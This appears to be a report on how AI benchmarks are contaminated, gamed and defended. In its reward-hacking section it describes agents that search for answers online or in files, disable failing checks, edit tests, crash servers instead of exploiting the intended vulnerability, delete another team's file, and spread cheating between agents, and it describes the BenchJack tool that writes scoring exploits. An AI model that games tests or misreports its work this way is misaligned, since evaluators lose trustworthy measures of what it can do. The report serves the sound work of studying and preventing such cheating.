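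The 50% threshold is very lenient, though. Suppose the solutions to games A and B are each 200 lines long, and 80% of the code is the same. A joint program needs the 160 shared lines and 40 more for each game, or 240 lines. That is 40% shorter than the combined 400 lines, so the games count as different. To fail the test, they would need a joint program of 200 lines or fewer, so solving the second game would require no extra code.

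If B is a more complicated version of A, the test may never detect the similarity. Suppose the shortest solution to A has 200 lines and the shortest solution to B has 240. Any joint program also solves B, so it needs at least 240 lines, which is above the threshold of 220 (half of the combined 440). In practice the separate solutions may be longer than necessary, which raises the threshold, so a joint program could sometimes fall below it. The test is still better at catching near-copies than at ensuring variety, and ARC Prize doesn't report how many games failed it.

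### Generated tasks and canary strings

Some benchmarks avoid keeping a fixed set of tasks secret by generating new ones for each test, as KidGym does with its mazes.

But a developer can use the same generator, or write a similar one, to train a model on a million mazes. The model may learn a procedure that works only for mazes with coloured keys and doors. A generator that changed the rules as well as the layout would offer more protection, but designers would have to do more work to make sure that each new game was solvable and not trivial.

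A canary string is a long random code that designers put in every file of a published benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Testers can also ask a model to complete the code, because a model that can do so was almost certainly trained on a document that included it.

BIG-bench has had a canary string from the start, but OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that parts of the benchmark had ended up in the model's training data, and left it out of the results. A canary works only if developers look for it, and people often copy tasks into forum posts or videos without it. The string can also appear on pages that contain no tasks, so a model that can reproduce it wasn't necessarily trained on the test. A canary also doesn't stop developers from training on new tasks of the same kind.

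### Checking whether a model recognises a game

Before using a game, designers can also check whether it is familiar to a model. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 12 new video games for *OmniGameArena*, including an obstacle race, a shooting game and a delivery game for two players. Before release, they searched the web for the exact names, task phrases, rules and scoring events they planned to use, and excluded anything they found. They then showed screenshots to a model such as Gemini and asked it to name each game and describe how it works. They did the same for three older benchmarks.

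| Benchmark | Games | Model named the game | Model described the mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| LMGame-Bench | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| ORAK | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| OmniGameArena | 12 | 0% | 50% |

The older benchmarks use existing games, so a model may already know their rules and strategies from guides and forums. OmniGameArena's games are newly invented, so a model could hardly have named them, and the 0% naming rate shows mainly that they don't look like famous games.

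The model also correctly described the mechanics of six of the new games. Lin and colleagues treat such descriptions as a sign that rules have leaked from training data. But these games were new, so the model more likely worked out the rules from the pictures. The rules are easy to guess from a screenshot of a runner, some obstacles and a finish line. The model may have done the same with some of the older games, so the 100% figures probably overstate how much it remembered.

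Recognition is also only a warning sign. A model may know the rules of chess and still play badly, or fail to recognise a new shooting game but benefit from having learned about hundreds of others. The web search is similarly limited, because it finds only exact phrases that were online before the release.

ARC Prize tries to limit what models can recognise in its games. It gives each game a four-character code, such as ls20, and keeps the informal names private because a name could hint at the goal.

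### Claude Fable 5 and data retention

In June 2026, the rule against retaining data conflicted with a safety measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on condition that it could keep every user's prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company needed the data for safety work on its most capable models, and that the retention requirement applied on every platform from 9 June.

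To test the model, ARC Prize would have had to leave its semi-private puzzles and games on Anthropic's systems for a month. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests and offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Anthropic would have kept the data for safety reviews, but ARC Prize would have had no way to confirm that nobody used it for anything else, such as training.

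Prompt screening caused a different problem for other testers of Fable 5. Anthropic's software checked each prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity, and either refused flagged prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI recorded two scores on a set of graduate-level science questions, neither of which measures Fable 5's own ability: 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

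ARC Prize did eventually get results for Fable 5. Its list now shows 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but still no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry is dated 9 June, the day the retention rule took effect, and the list doesn't include the dates or terms of the tests.

Accounts differ on how Anthropic changed the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company gave way to business customers less than three months after the launch. But Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2, requires 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Both could be true if Anthropic now grants exceptions to approved customers. ARC Prize may have received one, since it lists an ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.2, but neither organisation has explained the arrangement.

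The episode shows how much an outside tester depends on the companies it tests. A provider can delay an independent score by changing its terms of service, even if it doesn't want to avoid the test.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also raise its published score by testing many versions and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site let some companies test models privately and withdraw the ones that did badly. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

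Even if 27 versions are equally good, their measured scores will differ by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations too high, or about 20 points if the standard deviation is 10 points. If the versions differ in quality, the one with the highest score is probably better than average, but its score is still likely to be too high.

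Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies received most of the data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company that sees more of users' questions can train its models to answer similar ones.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed parts of the analysis, replying that any provider may submit models for testing and that one provider choosing to submit more doesn't make the process unfair to others. But equal access doesn't make the scores accurate, because picking the best of many results produces scores that are too high. Fresh votes on the released model can gradually reduce the error from lucky results, though not the effect of tuning a model to voters' tastes.

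Selection can also happen within a single result. Zeng and colleagues first ran their Schema harness with Claude Opus 4.8, reran every game that scored below 80 with Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. They disclose this rule, which produced a total of 98.98%. Rerunning failures can raise a score without any improvement in ability. For example, a system that has a 70% chance of finishing each game, and scores either 100 or 0, would average 70 with one run per game. If it could rerun each failure once, it would average 70 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. Schema's second runs used a stronger model, so some of its gain may be real, but ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure a first encounter with each game.

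ARC Prize's policy includes some protection against selective reporting. Sponsors can't block or delay a result, and ARC Prize must publish its results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release. If it leaves out a reasoning level, it must say so and explain why. But the 30 days start only when a model is released, so if a company had several unreleased versions tested and released one, the policy wouldn't clearly require ARC Prize to publish results for the others. ARC Prize tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool, but the policy doesn't limit how many versions a company can have tested. Publishing that number alongside each score would let readers judge how much selection had taken place.

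### Verified and community scores

ARC Prize keeps two leaderboards. For the verified leaderboard, it runs the tests itself, on games that the developers haven't seen. Teams report their own scores on the community leaderboard, where every ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the public games. Community entries have to be reproducible and general-purpose, but ARC Prize warns that it can't confirm their scores.

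The community scores show how quickly results on public games can rise. In May 2026, the OpenClaw harness, which ARC Prize had adapted for the games and equipped with memory and code tools, scored 5.2% at a cost of $2,912. By the end of July, three other harnesses had reached 99% or more, one of them for $400. Better models may account for part of the rise, but the leaderboard's table doesn't state which model each team used.

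An exceptional community entry can move to the verified leaderboard. Its developers must publish the complete system. ARC Prize checks the code for anything that could record or transmit the hidden tasks, then runs the system on the semi-private set. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts the new score if it is within 15 percentage points of the public one.

That check works well for high scores, because a harness that scored 100% by replaying human moves would fail on games with no recorded moves. It is of little use for low scores, because a system that memorised enough to score 14% on the public games could score zero on the hidden ones and still be within the limit. It also can't detect a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, which should do well on both sets.

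### Sponsors and the outside panel

Some AI companies may help pay for the tests that ARC Prize runs on their models. When ARC Prize announced its verification programme in November 2025, it also announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. Their money was to pay for more and better games, technical infrastructure and wider access for researchers.

In its policy, ARC Prize promises that sponsors get no access to hidden games and no influence over methods, choice of models or publication dates. The foundation discloses its donors. Staff and board members who hold shares in a laboratory, advise it, or have worked or will work there must declare this and stay out of decisions about testing it. These rules deal with direct favours but can't remove the foundation's broader dependence on the laboratories, which also supply free computing credits, early access to models and the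 agreements on data retention. ARC Prize refused to test Fable 5 on Anthropic's original terms, which is some evidence that it will give up a prominent result to protect its tests.

An outside panel of academics also reviews the process. The original announcement named four members, whose job was to audit the testing methods, oversee the use of hidden tests and help write guidelines. More members were expected to join. By November 2026 the policy listed three: the psychologist Todd Gureckis and the computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra.

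The panel gives the policy and methods a "high-level review" but doesn't check every result. It might notice a flawed scoring rule, but it could easily miss a mistake in a single run or a provider that had secretly kept the games. If someone appears to have broken the rules, ARC Prize investigates and consults the panel, but its own board recommends what to do. Possible penalties include removing a score, publicly declaring it invalid and banning the developer from future tests. An outside auditor with access to the hidden games could check more thoroughly by rerunning a random sample of the official tests, but this would let one more party see the games.

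## How can a system pass without the capability being tested?

Secret games and freshly generated puzzles protect a test against memorised answers, but a system can pass a task it has never seen and still lack the capability the test is meant to measure. Without breaking any rules, it may guess, try every possibility, follow a cue in the wording, or recognise a familiar kind of question and give the usual answer. To detect such shortcuts, researchers change a task so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer, or they run a program that can only use the shortcut and see how well it scores.

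### The mislabelled bag of popcorn

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, know and want. One classic test for children uses a container with a misleading label. In a text version that Michal Kosinski gave to language models, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside and reads the label. The model has to predict what she believes is in it. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%.

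In another classic test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves the room, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 assigned a 98% probability to John still thinking the cat was in the basket. Kosinski concluded that language models could match nine-year-olds on such tasks.

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed theory-of-mind stories so that the usual answer became wrong. In one version a bag is transparent, and in another a character can't read. GPT-3.5 still gave the usual answer a probability of at least 87% in all eight versions.

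Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested four models from 2025 that reason before answering (Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini). It used new stories with the same kinds of change, because the old ones might have entered the training data. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the true contents or location, and the newer models' average score on the new stories.

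| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| The labelled container is transparent | 0% | 94% |
| The character can't read | 0% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has said what is inside | 2% | 94% |
| The character filled the container and wrote the label | 10% | 88% |
| Both hiding places are transparent | 0% | 13% |
| The object is on the hiding places, not in them | 0% | 0% |
| The person who moves the object phones to say so | 0% | 100% |
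| The question is about the person who moved the object | 1% | – |

In its reasoning summary for one of the failed stories, Claude called the problem a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer. It seems to have recognised the type of story and missed the change. Reasoning did help with the other changes. Across the 14 questions, Claude averaged 71% with reasoning and 50% without it.

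A change in a system's answer caused by details that shouldn't matter can also reveal a shortcut. When Ullman's transparent-bag story ended with Sam delighted to find the bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn as the food she loves, at 58%. An accidental double space in the prompt switched its answer to chocolate.

A large gap between scores on two kinds of question is stronger evidence. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a test in which some characters have a false belief about where an object is and others have a true one. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. A system that always answered as if the character were mistaken would score 100% and 0%. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency, scoring 38.5% on false-belief questions and 80.5% on true-belief ones. The two models' average scores, 68% and 59.5%, don't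 show this difference.

Follow-up questions can help too. *CoMMET* (2026), a benchmark that uses pictures and text, found that most errors on one task about beliefs and desires came at the end, when the model had to explain why a character was surprised or confused.

### Harder and ambiguous questions

Ullman argues that a few telling failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplication problems correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it probably memorised the answers and never learned to multiply. This reasoning works only if the new problem requires no additional ability. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they would lose track of the intermediate results.

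In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) looked for such extra requirements in the transparent-container story by adding one piece of information at a time and recording how often GPT-4 chose the correct one of two answers.

| Added to the story | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container | 40% |
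| She looks at it and visualizes what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| She looks at it and recognizes what it says | 27% |

Guessing would give 50%, so at 20% GPT-4 was consistently following the label. Pi and colleagues conclude that it failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises the contents. The last two rows support this. They differ by only a few words, so a longer story or the mere mention of a mental state can't explain most of the gain. But once the story says that she recognises the contents, the model has little left to work out, so the 90% isn't good evidence of theory of mind either.

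De Haan and colleagues similarly suggest that the two stories their models failed require the reader to picture the scene. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. But the 2025 models had little trouble with a story about a transparent shoe box, where the text states that you can see what is inside. In the harder story, a character called Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves, and someone moves it to an aquarium. The reader has to realise that Adu will see the flower when he comes back.

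Even a careful reader might not assume that Adu has seen the flower. He enters the room, but the story doesn't mention him looking around, and the question of where he "will look for" the flower suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. Ullman's story about a cat on a basket included the sentence "John looks around the room", but the 2026 version leaves it out. The models' zeros may therefore partly reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear text. In a forum discussion of Ullman's bag story, *a tom test popcorn or chocolate*, one human reader also answered "chocolate" and complained about how the prompt specified the situation. Giving the altered stories to a group of people would show which ones are unclear.

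The altered stories are also flawed as tests of theory of mind, because the character's belief matches the facts in nearly all of them. A system could pass by ignoring beliefs and reporting where things are, though it would then fail the original stories. A system that assumed everyone was mistaken would have the opposite results. A better test would pair each original with an altered version and give credit only for getting both right, which neither strategy would do.

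Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and others that then retrieve the answer. The first group seems to detect mismatches in general, such as a photograph that no longer matches the scene, not only false beliefs.

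This mechanism is a legitimate way to pass a test of whether the model can keep an outdated belief separate from the facts. Passing is weaker evidence that the model understands minds, because the same mechanism also works for photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has processes specific to beliefs.

### Planning with meaningless names

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the solver moves blocks one at a time to build particular stacks. A language model usually receives a formal description of the blocks, the possible actions, the starting position and the goal. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with meaningless names, so "stack" might become "xqv". A conventional planning program does equally well on both because it doesn't use the names' meanings. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on Mystery Blocksworld.

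Renaming doesn't change the right answer, and a program can check every plan, so ambiguity can't explain a failure, though it could with the altered stories.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. The models had no tools. The table shows how many problems each system solved. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from a later revision of the paper. Scorpion Maidu is a prize-winning planning program.

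| | All, ordinary names | All, random names | Blocksworld, ordinary names | Blocksworld, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

GPT-4.1 lost all of its successes when the names were removed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes and nearly matched the planning program. Familiar wording therefore can't explain most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successes.

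Gemini might still have recognised the problems by their structure. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, and never the other four. If recognition had helped much, the number of problems it solved should have fallen less in the domains it recognised. It solved seven fewer in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is only a rough check because the domains differ in other ways, but it gives no sign that the model was depending on recall.

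The remaining drop doesn't prove that the lost successes were shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have failed some of these problems only because it ran out of tokens. People would probably also find it harder to plan when actions have random names.

Smaller studies of renaming leave the same doubt. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the action and relation names replaced. The model solved 27 with the ordinary names and 16 with all of them replaced. Renaming didn't change the length of the shortest solutions, so the problems' logic can't explain the drop. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions, some of which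 may have been slips in handling strange names rather than errors in planning.

One way to separate reading from planning is to have the model translate the problem into a formal language for a planning program to solve. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) found that renaming had little effect on this approach but severely hurt models that wrote the plans themselves. The models could evidently read the renamed problems. The paper takes the contrast as a sign of some memorisation. That is plausible, but the contrast could also arise because a planner has to keep track of the strange names over many steps, while a translator can deal with one statement at a time.

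### Random play and the state graph

In interactive tests, an agent that gets many tries may also win by luck. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize checked its games for this before release. A program first played at random for up to 50,000 steps to confirm that no level could be won by accident. In a second test, random play lasted up to a million steps and had to fail every level after the tutorial. A third run of a million steps covered all levels, mainly to find crashes and other bugs.

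A long run without a win suggests that winning by luck is rare, but it doesn't give the probability. To estimate that, ARC Prize built a state graph, a map of everything that can happen in a level. Each point is one state of the game, including anything hidden from the player, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. If two series of actions lead to the same state, they end at the same point.

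The chance of winning from a state is then the average of the chances after each possible action. Suppose a state has four actions, of which one wins, one loses and two change nothing. If *p* is the chance of winning, then

*p* = ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × *p*,

which gives *p* = ½. For a large level, the program may not be able to map every state, but it can still calculate limits on the probability. ARC Prize's rule was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

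Tutorial levels are an exception, because they must be easy enough to teach the controls. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts. A random player might well win such a level within 50,000 steps, and the paper doesn't explain how that fits with the first check. The exception has little effect on the scores, because the first level has the least weight.

A level can pass the 1-in-10,000 rule without requiring much thought. A random click has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting a particular cell, so two random clicks have about a 1 in 17 million chance of hitting two particular cells in order. But if those cells are the only bright squares on an otherwise empty screen, almost anyone would try them.

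The rule also offers little protection against systematic search. A level might require eight key presses in the right order, with four keys to choose from. A correct press lights a lamp, and a wrong one sends the player back to the start. Random play succeeds once in 65,536 attempts (4<sup>8</sup>), so the level easily satisfies the rule. But a program that remembers which presses lit a lamp makes at most three wrong presses at each position, so it finishes within 116 actions without any idea what the lamps mean.

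### When search is the ability

The 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 showed how well this kind of search could do. Entrants had three public games to work with, and the organisers scored their agents on three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won with 12.58% and completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could try fewer actions that did nothing. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%. It built a state graph from the screens it had seen, much as ARC Prize did to check its levels. These scores aren't comparable with those from 2026, because ARC Prize has since changed the games and the scoring formula.

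*ARC-AGI-3* describes both entries as searching widely until they find a winning combination by chance. This is slightly unfair to StochasticGoose, because learning which actions have an effect is part of exploration, one of the four abilities the benchmark is supposed to test. A person who starts an unfamiliar game also presses keys to see what happens. But predicting that the screen will change doesn't require any idea of what the change means or what the goal is, so StochasticGoose's score is poor evidence of modelling or goal-setting.

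Whether search counts as a shortcut depends partly on whether the agent searches internally or in the real game. Scorpion Maidu's search is legitimate planning because it has the rules and tries out moves internally. Tycho similarly writes a simulator of a game and plans with it. An agent that searches by making moves in the real game may never learn the rules. Action-efficiency scoring penalises this kind of search. If people needed 10 actions for the level with the lamps, the 116-action search would score less than 1%.

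However, if the level gives no clue to the right order, people have to search too. Their trials raise the human baseline, and an agent that searches efficiently deserves a good score. If a pattern on the screen shows the order, a good score should require noticing it.

Researchers could test what an agent has learned by giving it a new level with the same rules and a different layout. An agent that has worked out what the keys do should need fewer trials than before, while one that only searches will need about as many. Researchers could also publish a search-only program's score alongside the agents' scores, as CheeseBench does with random moves. This would show how much of an agent's score requires more than search.

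### Agentic Cognitive Depth

*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, October 2026) proposes making such comparisons a standard part of testing agents. Researchers would take a task from an existing benchmark, change it in controlled ways, and score the agent from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria. They would report these scores beside the usual success rate.

| Criterion | Example of a change | What a good agent does |
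|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Edit relevant and irrelevant details | Responds differently only to the relevant edits |
| Temporal continuity | Insert facts that contradict later information | Remembers the facts and notices the contradiction |
| Multimodal coordination | Take away some tools or types of input | Does better with all of them than with the best one alone |
| Adaptive interaction | Put different kinds of error into a tool's output | Changes its approach to suit the error |
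| Metacognitive monitoring | Include tasks that are impossible | Recognises the failure and adjusts its effort |

The first criterion combines the methods of the theory-of-mind and planning studies. Renaming a block is an irrelevant edit, so the plan should stay the same apart from the names. Making a bag transparent is a relevant edit, so the answer should change. An agent that never changes its answer would do well on irrelevant edits and badly on relevant ones.

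Upreti and colleagues use the term "capability overstatement" when an agent's total score passes the benchmark's threshold but its score on one of the criteria falls below a separate threshold. They consider this evidence that the total reflects something other than the capability.

So far the proposal offers only criteria, with no measurements of agents. Its example profiles are illustrative, and its ratings of existing benchmarks are the researchers' own judgements. It leaves the benchmark to future work and suggests ARC-AGI-3 as one place to start.

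It also doesn't set the thresholds, which could decide the result. Qwen 2.5-72B solved 67.5% of the Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 40% with meaningless ones. If the benchmark's threshold were 60%, the model's ability would count as overstated if success after renaming had to reach 50%, but not if it only had to reach 40%.

A low score on a changed task is ambiguous, like the failures on Ullman's stories, because the change may have made the task harder or less clear. The low score may also reflect an ability that the original task never required. Upreti and colleagues accept that a program that summarises a text in one step has little use for memory or planning, so low scores on those criteria wouldn't make its success on the original task misleading. Testing people on the changed tasks would help show whether a change had made a task harder in itself, but their procedure doesn't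 include this.

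## How do agents exploit the scoring, and what prevents it?

Some agents get a high score by finding the answers during the test or by interfering with the scorer. This is called reward hacking, and it differs from guessing or searching through a game, where the agent still plays the game. A question-answering model has few chances to reward hack because it can only write an answer. Agents have more chances because many can run code, edit files and search the web, often on the same computer that holds the tests.

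In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published a study of cheating in its own tests of agents. NIST's *Background* to the study points out that running code lets an agent complete tasks in many new ways that the designers didn't intend. Hamin and Edelman, who present the findings for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the designers built it. The definition doesn't depend on the agent's motives or on whether anyone told it the rules. An agent that looks up a solution because nobody forbade it still hasn't shown that it can solve the problem.

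Hamin and Edelman distinguish two ways agents exploit the scoring. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the solution during the test, rather than having seen it in training. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

### Eight kinds of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of reward hacking and sorts the underlying design flaws into eight patterns.

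| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can affect the scoring |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in a file or online |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs code or commands that the agent supplied |
| A judge open to persuasion | Text in the agent's answer can sway the language model that grades it |
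| Weak text matching | An answer passes because it contains certain words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than correctness |
| Misplaced trust | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights |

Some of these flaws do harm only in combination. Open internet access doesn't reveal the answers unless someone has put them online.

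The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench from the project's recorded history, which included the real fixes. Its developers reported a score of 81.4%, but without those answers it would have scored about 61%.

### Auditing benchmarks with BenchJack

Wang and colleagues then built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to look for such flaws before anyone runs a real test. It first maps how a benchmark works, including every point where the scorer handles something a tested agent can influence. It then checks the code against the eight patterns and tries to write an exploit that gets the highest possible score without solving any task.

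An exploit counts only if it works under real test conditions. BenchJack must run it through the benchmark's official starting point with a default or minimal agent, and the exploit can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. A high score for no real work then confirms the flaw.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that BenchJack had found a working exploit for each of ten popular benchmarks of coding, web browsing and other computer work. Nine of the exploits earned nearly perfect scores. The exception was on AgentBench, a mixed collection of tasks, where less than 90% of the tasks were exploitable.

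BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, but these are the tool's own findings, and only the ten exploits demonstrate that a flaw can produce a false score. The number of flaws is also a poor measure of how vulnerable a benchmark is, because most flaws affected either one task or every task. A benchmark with 20 flaws that each affect one task could be safer than a benchmark with a single flaw that affects every task.

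Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it attacked the repaired versions. The first repair cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, the share was under 10% in all four, and zero in WebArena and OSWorld. The paper gives the starting share as near 100%, which is slightly too high for AgentBench.

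The first repair had worked best on these four benchmarks, so their results don't show that most benchmarks can be fixed this way. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. Both the attacker and the repairer ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same flaws, and a stronger attacker might succeed.

Benchmarks with the same type of flaw can differ in how hard they are to fix. Misplaced trust was the main flaw in both OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, but only OSWorld became secure. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. If the agent and the scorer run in the same process, for example, designers have to rebuild the benchmark instead of patching it.

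### What models do without being asked

BenchJack's agent had instructions to find exploits, so its results show how vulnerable the benchmarks are, not how often models cheat. Evaluators examine logs of ordinary tests to find that out.

CAISI searched its past logs with an AI tool and had people check every successful case. Cybench and CVE-Bench both test hacking skill. In Cybench the agent must find a hidden string of text, and in CVE-Bench it must exploit a particular software vulnerability. The percentages are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

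| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding the hidden string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling a check that the code was failing | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashing the server without using the vulnerability | 4.8% |

CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts to exploit the scoring were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the hidden string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't help because the benchmark restores them before scoring.

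Later studies found much higher rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating. Kouremetis compares this with CAISI's 0.3% and calls the problem at least ten times worse than earlier audits suggested. But the two studies used different models and instructions, and CAISI's figure is a lower bound, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that models have become more prone to cheating.

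The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that every model it examined tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Both rates include unsuccessful attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with Kouremetis's 15%.

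The newest figures, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, give the share of runs in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to measure how readily agents cheat, so the rates don't show what share of a model's successes on an ordinary benchmark are false. An earlier test of the same kind, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models.

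It isn't clear whether stronger models cheat more. NIST cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that gave models impossible versions of standard tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no such trend and suggests that training methods matter more than capability.

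Models seem more likely to search for existing answers when a task is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models coding problems in an environment that contained no answers. Nearly every model looked for them anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, searching the project's history and then the rest of the file system. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers.

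Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents and told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent that keeps notes between tasks might similarly learn to cheat from its own earlier runs, so testers who want to treat the runs as independent should clear its memory.

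### Separating the agent from the scorer

The most basic defence is to put the scorer where the agent can't reach it. When the agent finishes, the tester copies its work into a clean environment with the original tests and scores it there.

SWE-bench Verified restores the tests, which defeated the edits that CAISI saw. BenchJack still got a nearly perfect score because the benchmark runs the tests in an environment that the agent's submission can alter, then accepts the results.

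It is difficult to separate the agent's code from the scorer completely because the scorer usually has to run the code to see whether it works. A safer design runs the code in one environment and sends only its outputs to another, where the scorer compares them with the correct answers. The agent's code then never handles the correct answers or the final result.

Isolating the scorer from the agent can't correct a scorer that tests for the wrong thing. In one of CAISI's cases, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check fail. It disabled the check instead and passed the tests without interfering with the scorer.

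### Restricting access to answers

Designers can also remove answers from the agent's environment and limit its internet access. NIST reports that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. Answers can also remain in the environment by accident. CAISI found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a configuration file.

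Blocking the whole internet can make a test unrealistic, since human experts look things up. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now keeps coding agents offline during its tests but lets cybersecurity agents install software and visit approved sites.

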